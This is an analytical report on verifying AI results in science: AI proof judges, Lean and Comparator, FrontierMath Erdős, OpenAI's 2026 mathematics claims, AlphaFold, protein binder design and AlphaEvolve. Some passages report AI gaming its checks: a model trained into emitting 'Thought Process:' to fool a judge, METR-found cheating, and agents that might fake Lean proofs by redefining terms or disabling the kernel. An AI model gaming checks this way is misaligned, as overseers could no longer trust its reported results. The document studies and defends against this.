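Proofs are hard for AI judges to assess. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong assertion can ruin a proof even if every later step follows correctly from it, and that the proof may show no obvious sign of the error. A judge that rewards fluent writing will miss such mistakes.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) compared seven AI judges with 48 human experts, who graded more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. Several judges gave noticeably higher marks than the experts did. The most lenient, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed about 70% of those they failed. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated marks by up to 0.18 on a scale from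 0 to 1.

Even much lower false acceptance rates may not be low enough. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tested language models on proving lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a theorem) from new mathematics papers. In the September 2025 round, AI judges accepted between 7% and 12.3% of the proofs, depending on the model. Mathematicians reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed only 67% to 83% of them. If the judges rejected no correct proofs, these figures imply a false acceptance rate of only 2% to 3%. Because so many of the attempts were wrong, even this low rate meant that about a fifth to a third of the accepted proofs were wrong.

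By this formula, a more capable system needs a less strict check to reach the same reliability. The best model in LemmaBench's later rounds proved 40.8% of lemmas, according to the benchmark's AI judge. If that figure is right and the false acceptance rate stayed at 2.5%, about 96% of accepted proofs would now be correct without any improvement in the judge.

However, the false acceptance rate may rise as systems improve, because the errors they still make can be harder to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checks, describes one AI check that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a stronger one. At a false acceptance rate of 83%, more than half of the accepted answers would be wrong even for a system with a 40.8% success rate.

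Gupta and Joshi also report that the rates vary greatly between checks. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. A simple program that compared each answer with the known solution accepted none, but it rejected 10.4% of correct answers, often because of formatting. One specialised AI check accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, though the researchers had planted those wrong answers. A check this strict would suit a search for rare discoveries, since the user could make up for the correct results it rejected with more attempts.

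Testing a check on a fixed set of answers can overstate its reliability, because developers also use checks to train AI models, and a model may learn to exploit a check's weaknesses. One judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock phrases about reasoning. After developers trained a model against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:" and nothing useful. The same risk arises when an agent searches for anything that will pass, as in the cheating METR found when testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

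Letting the judge ask questions can help within limits. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one model defend its answers to graduate-level science questions while a smaller model challenged weak points. The smaller model accepted 77% of answers without changes, and 84.2% of these were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. But most of the original answers were correct, and the figures imply that the smaller model accepted about half of the wrong ones, so it would be almost useless for checking a system that succeeds 2% of the time. On a harder set of expert questions, Humanity's Last Exam, some weaker pairs of models accepted wrong answers at least as readily as correct ones.

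The best AI judges may do better than these averages suggest. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that leading models judge proofs well, but found them too expensive for a large benchmark. The cheaper models it tried were inaccurate or favoured the work of particular models. A laboratory with one important result to check can easily afford a leading model, but someone who needs to sort a million attempts may not be able to.

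### Checks ranked by cost and soundness

The table ranks common checks roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though a short laboratory test can cost less than an expert's careful reading of a long proof.

| Check | Cost of one check | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | Computer time, once someone has written the proof in a formal language | Almost perfect for the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one |
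| Comparison with a known answer | Computer time | High, but a correct answer can hide invalid reasoning, and open problems have no known answer |
| Tests or a score for a program | Computer time, plus the work of writing good tests | High only for the cases that the tests cover |
| AI judge | Computer time, which is substantial for the best models | Ranges from a few per cent false acceptance to well over half |
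| Expert reading | From under an hour for a university exercise to months for a long proof | Often good, but experts overlook errors |
| Laboratory experiment | Materials, equipment and staff time, often over days or months | Depends on the design, and repetition reduces errors due to chance |
| Clinical trial | Years, and about $2 billion per drug for a full series | High for the effects it measures in the patients it includes |

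Experts can read proofs of standard problems fairly quickly. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent more than 1,000 hours reading proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof. Research papers take longer and are harder to judge. Many wrong or fragile claims pass expert review in the social sciences, as SCORE's replication rate of about half shows.

More expensive checks are not necessarily sounder. Proof checkers are among the cheapest checks and by far the soundest, which gives mathematics an advantage over almost every other science. Medicine is at a disadvantage because researchers have to pay for the most expensive check to learn whether a drug works in patients.

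Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that a check's soundness depends above all on the evidence behind its verdict. Another language model's answer comes from outside the system under test, but it is not independent evidence, because both models are prone to similar errors. A physical measurement or the result of running a program is independent. By that reasoning, once one AI judge has approved a result, a simple experiment can add more evidence than several more AI judges would.

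Yin also distinguishes between confirming a proposed answer and showing that nothing is missing. Substituting a number into an equation shows that the number is a solution, but not that it is the only one. A chemist looking for one molecule that works has little need to know whether there are others, but a regulator reviewing a drug needs to know that no serious side effect has been missed.

Researchers can spend less on checking by running cheap tests before expensive ones. Suppose that 1% of candidates are correct and that a reliable test costs $1 million. Testing every candidate would cost $100 million per correct result. If a $1,000 screening test keeps all the correct candidates and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 6% of candidates go on to the expensive test, and the cost per correct result falls to about $6 million. Even if the screen wrongly rejected half of the correct candidates,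 the cost would be only about $11 million. AI judges that are too unreliable to confirm a discovery can still be useful for screening. The savings are limited because, even with a perfect screen, each discovery must still pass the final test, which takes years if it is a clinical trial.

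## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best case for premise 2, that enough important scientific tasks have sound checks. If an AI that usually fails can be useful to any science, it should be useful to mathematics.

### How Lean accepts a proof

Someone first writes the statement in Lean's language, using definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. A person or an AI then writes the proof as commands, which Lean expands into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Bugs elsewhere in Lean matter much less than bugs in the kernel, because the kernel rejects a faulty chain however it arose.

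A proof can still rest on something nobody has proved. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, which Lean treats as an extra assumption, or declare a new axiom. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom also describe several ways an AI agent could cheat. The agent could prove a theorem that only resembles the right one, redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivially true, or switch off the kernel's check.

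They guard against these tricks with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It compares the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. The user then has to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which Comparator runs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concedes that Lean surely has bugs, but predicts that wrong proofs will get through extremely rarely.

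No program can confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, the mathematician Paul Erdős posed a problem that uses the word "density", which has several possible readings. An AI agent from Google DeepMind disproved the statement on one reading and proved it on another. Both proofs are correct, but a third reading remains open. Comparing a formal statement with the original usually takes an expert far less work than reading a long proof.

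Formal proofs also make sound checks possible for more problems. Two earlier tests of AI on open problems accepted only answers that a program could check directly, such as a graph with a required property. Most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. The checking programs were also hard to write, and in July 2026 one of the tests dropped two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions. Lean can check proofs for any problem that someone can state with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them.

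### How often AI solves open problems

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, he added that outsiders often cannot tell how much a solution cost, how much mathematicians helped, or how much of it was already in the literature. A list of solved problems gives no success rate unless the developer also discloses how many problems it tried, and without that rate nobody can estimate what the next solution will cost.

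Two studies report failures as well as successes. In one, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran DeepMind's agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that contributors to an open-source library had formalised. The agent resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. These came from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously settled only four, by Adamczewski and Bloom's count. Erdős's hundreds of problems vary widely in importance, and many of those that AI has solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

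FrontierMath Erdős is a harder test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open. He considered these especially interesting and difficult, and picked only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each AI model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 to spend, 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

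As of 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 had solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five.

| Question | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large the numbers in a set must be if no two of its subsets have the same sum (problem 1) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
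| Whether a graph that is almost two-colourable can still need infinitely many colours (problem 74) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set (problem 126) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| How many edges force a graph to contain every tree of a given size (problem 548) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| How fast the number of edges can grow in graphs that avoid a given pattern (problem 571) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
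| 56 other conjectures | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

The table leaves out seven unsolved conjectures that Astra did not attempt to completion more than once.

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. It solved problem 74 on all six attempts, which would have had about a one in seven million chance of happening if its success rate had been 7% on every problem. Astra could solve a few problems reliably and probably couldn't solve most of the others. Repeated attempts made a difference only on problems 1, 548 and 571. GPT-5 had a similar pattern on METR's tasks.

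Epoch AI estimates that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution, so spending about eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600 in total, which means about 98% of the spending went on failures. But Lean rejected the failed proofs automatically, so nobody had to read them. Many universities spend more than $44,000 a year on a junior researcher, who could not count on solving a problem this difficult in that time.

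The first of these figures is imprecise because of a pricing mistake. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and Epoch AI's software assumed prices about half the actual ones, so the failed attempts in the benchmark run actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. The whole run cost about $37,000, or about $12,000 per solution if all three are counted.

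The scores also depend on one mathematician's taste and a single software setup. They may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model that finds a correct argument still fails if it can't formalise that argument within the budget.

### What OpenAI has claimed and how much Lean has checked

OpenAI's own announcements in 2026 are more spectacular than these scores, but they are harder to judge.

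| Announced | Claim | Lean proof | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | The unit distance conjecture is false | Yes | Other mathematicians have built on the result |
| 1 August | Ten results on long-standing problems | Yes, for all ten | Checked by Lean, with no gaps |
| 8 September | Fluid flow under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | Yes | Theorem checked, but the written proof does not match the code |
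| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results | About 42% of the main results | Three withdrawn and 14 revised; most await expert review |
| 26 October | The exponential time hypothesis is false | Yes | Experts reviewing it, as of late October |
| 26 October | The local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures are true | None announced | Proof released for experts to study, as of late October |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists in a mathematical sense | Yes | Accepted by a panel of physicists on 10 November, but a critic disputes what it proves |

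The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom counts its disproof among the few AI solutions to famous problems and calls those solutions a watershed. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents OpenAI's August results, which range from sphere packing to the theory behind cryptography. OpenAI says an internal version of Astra produced the mathematical arguments. OpenAI staff used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean code contains no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof.

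OpenAI estimates that the computing to find these solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) takes this to mean up to $2,000 per problem, and notes that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without solving. If Epoch AI had likewise left out the cost of Astra's failed attempts on FrontierMath Erdős, it would have understated its spending by a factor of nearly 50.

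The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) on this problem alone.

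OpenAI's proof covers a fluid under a smooth external force. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI regards the proof as confirming two of the statements in the institute's formulation. Whether a fluid can break down without such a force is a separate question. The institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

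### The 722 manuscripts of October

The October release is OpenAI's largest and least thoroughly checked. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists changes including repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and a fix to an outdated citation. If Lean had accepted a proof of each main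 theorem, the theorems would have stood despite any mistakes in the manuscripts.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit. This affects how much confidence the other manuscripts deserve, because an internal audit could have covered all of them, while outside readers could have examined only a few in a day. Either way, the 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised (2.4% of the total) are only the minimum number with faults.

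Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That would have taken OpenAI little effort, and readers could have separated the checked results from the rest before the errors were found.

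This time OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried, about 4,000 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 372 groups of results by 4,000 gives 9%, but this is not a reliable success rate. Some results are only partial solutions, others may be wrong, and OpenAI left out results it judged insignificant. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, which could have biased the sample towards problems it could solve.

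Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed. That list would show mathematicians which kinds of problem are still out of reach, as FrontierMath Erdős does. OpenAI has not released the prompts or the model either, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as "unverified" until people can replicate them.

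None of this weakens a result that has a Lean proof, because the proof is equally valid whether the AI needed one attempt or a thousand. Tao's complaint is about how capable and expensive the AI is, which Lean cannot measure.

### Why the Navier–Stokes paper and its code do not match

OpenAI published two versions of its Navier–Stokes proof: a paper for people to read and Lean code for a computer to check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the code does not confirm the paper, and they use a simple example to explain why.

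They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1. ChatGPT's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is still wrong.

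This can happen whenever a model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. Lean sees only the code, so it does not check whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the model can get a proof accepted only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues give two examples from the Navier–Stokes proof. One is a lemma that bounds a function's derivatives up to some order m. The paper claims to do this using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4, but the Lean version needs derivatives up to order m + 5 and therefore proves a weaker result. The other is a bound involving the fluid's pressure, where the paper and the Lean version reach different bounds by substantially different arguments. The researchers suspect there are more mismatches, but finding them by hand is slow. They do not claim that the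 written proof is wrong.

The mismatch hardly matters for the truth of the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who borrows the lemma from the paper would be relying on a claim that Lean has not checked. This is a practical risk because mathematicians often reuse such intermediate results.

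One remedy is to formalise every definition and lemma exactly as the paper states it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that this is much harder than finding any valid proof, because someone must confirm that each translation keeps its meaning. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. Their theorem rules out a method that works for all texts, but people or programs may still be able to translate a particular paper faithfully.

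### What formalisation costs

Lean proofs can take a lot of work to write. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long, but its Lean version is 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code was needed because the proof cites a deep theorem that was missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and so had to be derived from first principles.

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, but its formal version has only about a million lines, or 900 per page. The effort of formalising a proof therefore depends heavily on how much of the background someone has already formalised, and a short proof can take more work than a long one. If someone adds a missing theorem to Mathlib, later proofs can cite it with no extra work.

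AI has formalised some proofs quickly. It took 17 hours to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, a fifth of the time the agents had spent finding it. Formalising the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis took one day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). Yang–Mills took much longer. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI as dating the written proof to 9 September and the end of the formalisation to 16 October, 37 days later.

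These delays are short for mathematics, where experts can need months to review a long proof. Premise 2 therefore holds up well for problems that someone can state in Lean, provided that developers wait for the formal proof before they publish. If a developer publishes first, human readers have to check the proof themselves. In tests such as First Proof, experts grade written proofs by hand and have to repeat that work for every new system.

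### What a checked proof leaves open

A Lean proof establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but much can remain in dispute after that, as OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim shows. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. The Millennium Prize Problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists.

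Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked, at OpenAI's request, whether the proof's Lean statement matched the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* disagrees. Under the official problem description, it is not enough to prove "weak existence", which roughly means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing enough about that limit. An entrant must also establish further properties of the theory, and the post argues that OpenAI has not done so.

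Both sides can accept the Lean proof as valid, because they disagree only about whether it proves the statement the prize asks for. People have to settle that by reading the official description, since running Lean again would not help. The assessment of OpenAI's wider physics claims is less advanced. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists had released all 1,147 pages of the manuscript by late November, but their assessments of two related theories in it were still very incomplete.

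Lean cannot establish that a result is new either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom's website listed the problems as open because he did not know of those solutions. Lean proofs of these results would have been correct, but mathematicians had already proved them.

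Importance is even harder to measure. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered only seven relevant. Adamczewski and Bloom quote another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it. FrontierMath Erdős measures only the proving, because Erdős and others had already posed the questions.

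Use by other researchers is better evidence of a result's importance. OpenAI lists five papers that followed the unit distance result, including one co-written by Bloom that disproves another well-known conjecture. The prospects for the Yang–Mills proof are more modest. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work.

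Some results are useful before anyone understands the proof. The exponential time hypothesis implies that certain logic problems become exponentially harder to solve, in the worst case, as they grow. Hundreds of papers have relied on it to argue that fast methods for other problems cannot exist. A correct disproof would invalidate those arguments and give researchers reason to look for faster methods again, even before anyone understood it. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI's caution that finding practical methods will take significant further research.

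Mathematicians usually want the ideas behind a theorem as well, because they can apply those ideas elsewhere. The five Yang–Mills physicists wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University has a colleague who could not follow an October manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. Bloom says that experts have not yet properly digested Astra's five solutions, although he describes the proof of problem 548 as surprisingly short and elegant. While working through the disproof of problem 1, he recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

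AI may also help people understand its proofs. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents, though these need checking for the reasons that Bastounis and colleagues give. The average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians expect that understanding all the results could take months or years.

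## Predictions and designs tested by experiment

Lean can check a mathematician's proof automatically, but a chemist who wants to know whether a molecule works has to make it and measure it. Making and testing each candidate costs money, and the measurements can be misleading. In the experimental sciences, premise 2 therefore depends on how quick, cheap and trustworthy the measurements are.

### Hit rate and enrichment

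The hit rate is the share of proposed candidates that pass a test. Enrichment compares the hit rate with AI to the rate without it:

Enrichment = hit rate with AI / hit rate without AI

If 1 in 1,000 molecules in a chemist's collection binds to a chosen protein, the chemist needs 1,000 tests, on average, to find one that binds. If an AI proposes molecules of which 1 in 10 binds, the hit rate is 100 times higher (an enrichment of 100) and the average falls to 10 tests, even though nine in ten of the AI's proposals still fail.

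Enrichment can determine whether a small laboratory attempts a project. With only 20 tests, the chemist has a 2% chance of finding at least one hit at the lower rate and an 88% chance at the higher rate.

AI can multiply the hit rate many times over only where successes are rare without it. If 40% of candidates already pass without AI, even a perfect AI could raise the hit rate only by a factor of 2.5. Hit rates also depend on which candidates people count and how strict the test is, so published figures are seldom directly comparable.

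### AlphaFold and its confidence scores

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish predictive tasks, such as estimating how well a molecule binds to a protein, from generative tasks, such as proposing a molecule that binds. AlphaFold's task, predicting a protein's shape, is predictive.

Biologists test predictions of protein structure in a regular contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction), in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 won the fourteenth round (Noble, 2026, *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*). Its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment. DeepMind later published more than 200 million predicted structures, while experimenters had determined roughly 200,000 over several decades.

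Nobody can test 200 million predictions in a laboratory, so users depend on AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, that predicts how closely the local structure would match an experiment. DeepMind advises users to expect high accuracy above 90 and a generally correct backbone between 70 and 90. It advises against interpreting the shape of regions that score below 50, where the protein may have no fixed shape. In DeepMind's 2021 predictions for nearly all human proteins, 58% of amino acids scored above 70 and 36% above 90.

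A second score covers the position of one part of the protein relative to another. AlphaFold may predict both halves of a protein well but get the angle between them wrong, and someone who looked only at the local scores would miss the error.

These scores provide the discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues found lacking in AI agents on GAIA. A biologist can use the confident parts of a prediction and set the rest aside without repeating the experiment. But a high score does not guarantee accuracy. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with X-ray data and found that even the most confident parts had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures. Around 10% of these parts had errors serious enough to rule out detailed uses such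 as drug design.

Noble warns that researchers more easily accept an opaque model's wrong answer when it agrees with their hypothesis. She adds that few journals require rigorous evaluation of AI models, and that most ask only for accuracy and sometimes an explanation of how the model reached its results.

AlphaFold seems to have increased experimental work on protein structures rather than replaced it. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Laboratories chose whether to use AlphaFold, so the estimate may partly reflect other differences between those that did and those that didn't.

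AlphaFold plausibly causes at least some of the effect by helping researchers work out protein structures from X-ray data. X-rays scattered by a crystal give only part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, and researchers often get the rest from a rough model of the protein. AlphaFold can produce that model in minutes. The X-ray data then expose many of the model's mistakes, so a partly wrong prediction can still save months of work.

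### Proteins designed to bind a target

Designing a new protein is a generative task. The usual goal is a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a toxin or a molecule involved in a disease. Antibodies are natural binders, and many modern drugs are antibodies.

The AI company Chai Discovery reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) that about 16% of its antibody designs bound their targets. It put the rate for earlier computational methods below 0.1%, less than a hundredth as high. The company tested at most 20 designs against each of 52 targets and found at least one binder for half of the targets. If each design had had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would have produced a binder for about 97% of targets. The successes must therefore have been concentrated on certain targets, as Astra's were on certain Erdős problems.

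General-purpose models can now run much of the protein design process. IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* reports that the testing company Adaptyv Bio had Anthropic's Claude choose and operate specialised design tools. Claude started from a protocol written by experts, and robots and people made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets.

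DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, akrep zehrine karşı 318 bin protein tasarladı* reports on a later project that targeted five scorpion toxins and defined success more strictly. According to TGRT Haber's *Akrep zehrine karşı yapay zeka protein yaptı! Panzehir için umut veren çalışma*, a design counted as a hit only if two laboratories found consistent binding, the binding was strong enough, and the protein did not detectably attach to an unrelated human protein.

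| Project | Designs tested | Hit rate | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai Discovery's antibodies (2025) | Up to 20 for each of 52 targets | About 16% | Binding to the target |
| Claude and Adaptyv Bio (August 2026) | 1,320 | 26.8% | Binding to the target |
| Claude and scorpion toxins (October 2026) | 211 | 8.1% | Strong binding in two laboratories, and none to a control protein |

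The scorpion project's 8.1% success rate covers only the designs tested in a laboratory. Claude generated 318,484 designs, screened them by computer and picked nearly all of the 211 that the laboratories tested. Of all the designs, only about 1 in 18,700 is known to work. The screening took roughly 10,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, but no laboratory had to make the other 318,273 proteins.

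Of 60 designs aimed at a single toxin, 11 (18%) passed, but the project's designs meant to bind several toxins clearly failed. None of them met the criteria for more than one toxin, and a useful antivenom has to work against several.

Adaptyv Bio found a smaller enrichment when it compared Claude's designs with entries in its earlier design competitions. Against one target, TREM2, Claude's hit rate was 80%, compared with 38.3% in a previous competition, an enrichment of about 2. Entrants to such competitions commonly use AI design tools, so the comparison provides little evidence about design without AI. Claude's best binders were also stronger. One bound its target, the enzyme 15-PGDH, about 50 times more tightly than the best earlier entry.

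According to IBTimes UK, the former pharmaceutical executive Martin Shkreli considered the binding weak and argued that existing antibody fragments could often do the same job. A high hit rate has little practical value where laboratories already have fragments that work as well.

### When a candidate passes the test but fails at its purpose

Anthropic itself says that "protein binders are not drugs". A drug must also be safe, remain stable, reach the right tissue and change the course of a disease. A binding test is a proxy, a convenient substitute for testing whether a candidate works as a drug. Proxy failure occurs when a candidate passes the proxy but fails at its real purpose.

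The scorpion binders could still fail in this way. DonanımHaber notes that the laboratories used manufactured toxins rather than real venom, and that nobody has tested whether the proteins stop a toxin from harming cells or animals. Encouragingly, the two strongest binders attach near the spot where an antibody known to protect mice attaches.

RMF24's *Zaprojektowane przez AI białka neutralizują jad węży* reports that AI-designed proteins that bind snake toxins, from the laboratories of David Baker and Timothy Patrick Jenkins, protected mice. Between 80% and 100% of the treated mice survived otherwise lethal doses, depending on the dose, toxin and protein. The proteins do not yet protect against whole venom, which contains many toxins.

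When AI greatly raises the hit rate on a proxy test, such as binding, the cost of the whole project falls by a smaller factor. Suppose a binding test costs $100, an animal test costs $10,000, and 1 in 20 binders protects animals. The table compares the average cost of finding one protective molecule without AI, when 1 in 1,000 molecules binds, and with AI, when 1 in 10 does.

| | Without AI | With AI |
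|---|---|---|
| Binding tests | 20,000 | 200 |
| Cost of binding tests | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Animal tests | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of animal tests | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost | $2,200,000 | $220,000 |

A hundredfold enrichment cuts the cost of the search only tenfold, because the AI doesn't change the number of animal tests. Even a perfect binding predictor would leave $200,000 of animal tests. Including clinical trials, which come later and are far more expensive, would make the proportional saving even smaller.

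The calculation also holds only if the AI's binders are as likely to protect animals as any others. They may be less likely to if the AI has found an easy way to pass the proxy test. For example, a protein that sticks to everything would pass a simple binding test but be useless as a medicine. The scorpion project guarded against this by testing its designs on an unrelated human protein.

### AlphaEvolve and programs that chase a score

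Software has the same problem when the test is an automatic score. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores every candidate. The models propose changes to the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the next round builds on those with the highest scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this cycle to biological evolution, with the score as a measure of fitness.

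Most of the changes AlphaEvolve makes to programs can be useless without doing harm, because it discards low-scoring programs. DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reports that it matched the best known solution on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method derived from Volker Strassen's work in 1969.

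The value of AlphaEvolve's practical results is easier to judge. DeepMind says that one AlphaEvolve program for scheduling work in data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The program was tested in real use, so the result is less likely than that of a laboratory assay to be a poor proxy for practical benefit.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting them. Only correct programs with top scores return to the pool, so the search cannot gain speed by introducing errors that its tests detect. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) adapts an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to the problem of fitting as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without creating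 certain forbidden patterns. A computer can check each grid exactly, but finding a better grid does not prove that it is the best possible.

Comparing these systems is difficult because AlphaEvolve is not open to outside researchers. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one of the open-source successors and tests it directly against two open rivals, but its comparison with AlphaEvolve relies on the numbers DeepMind published.

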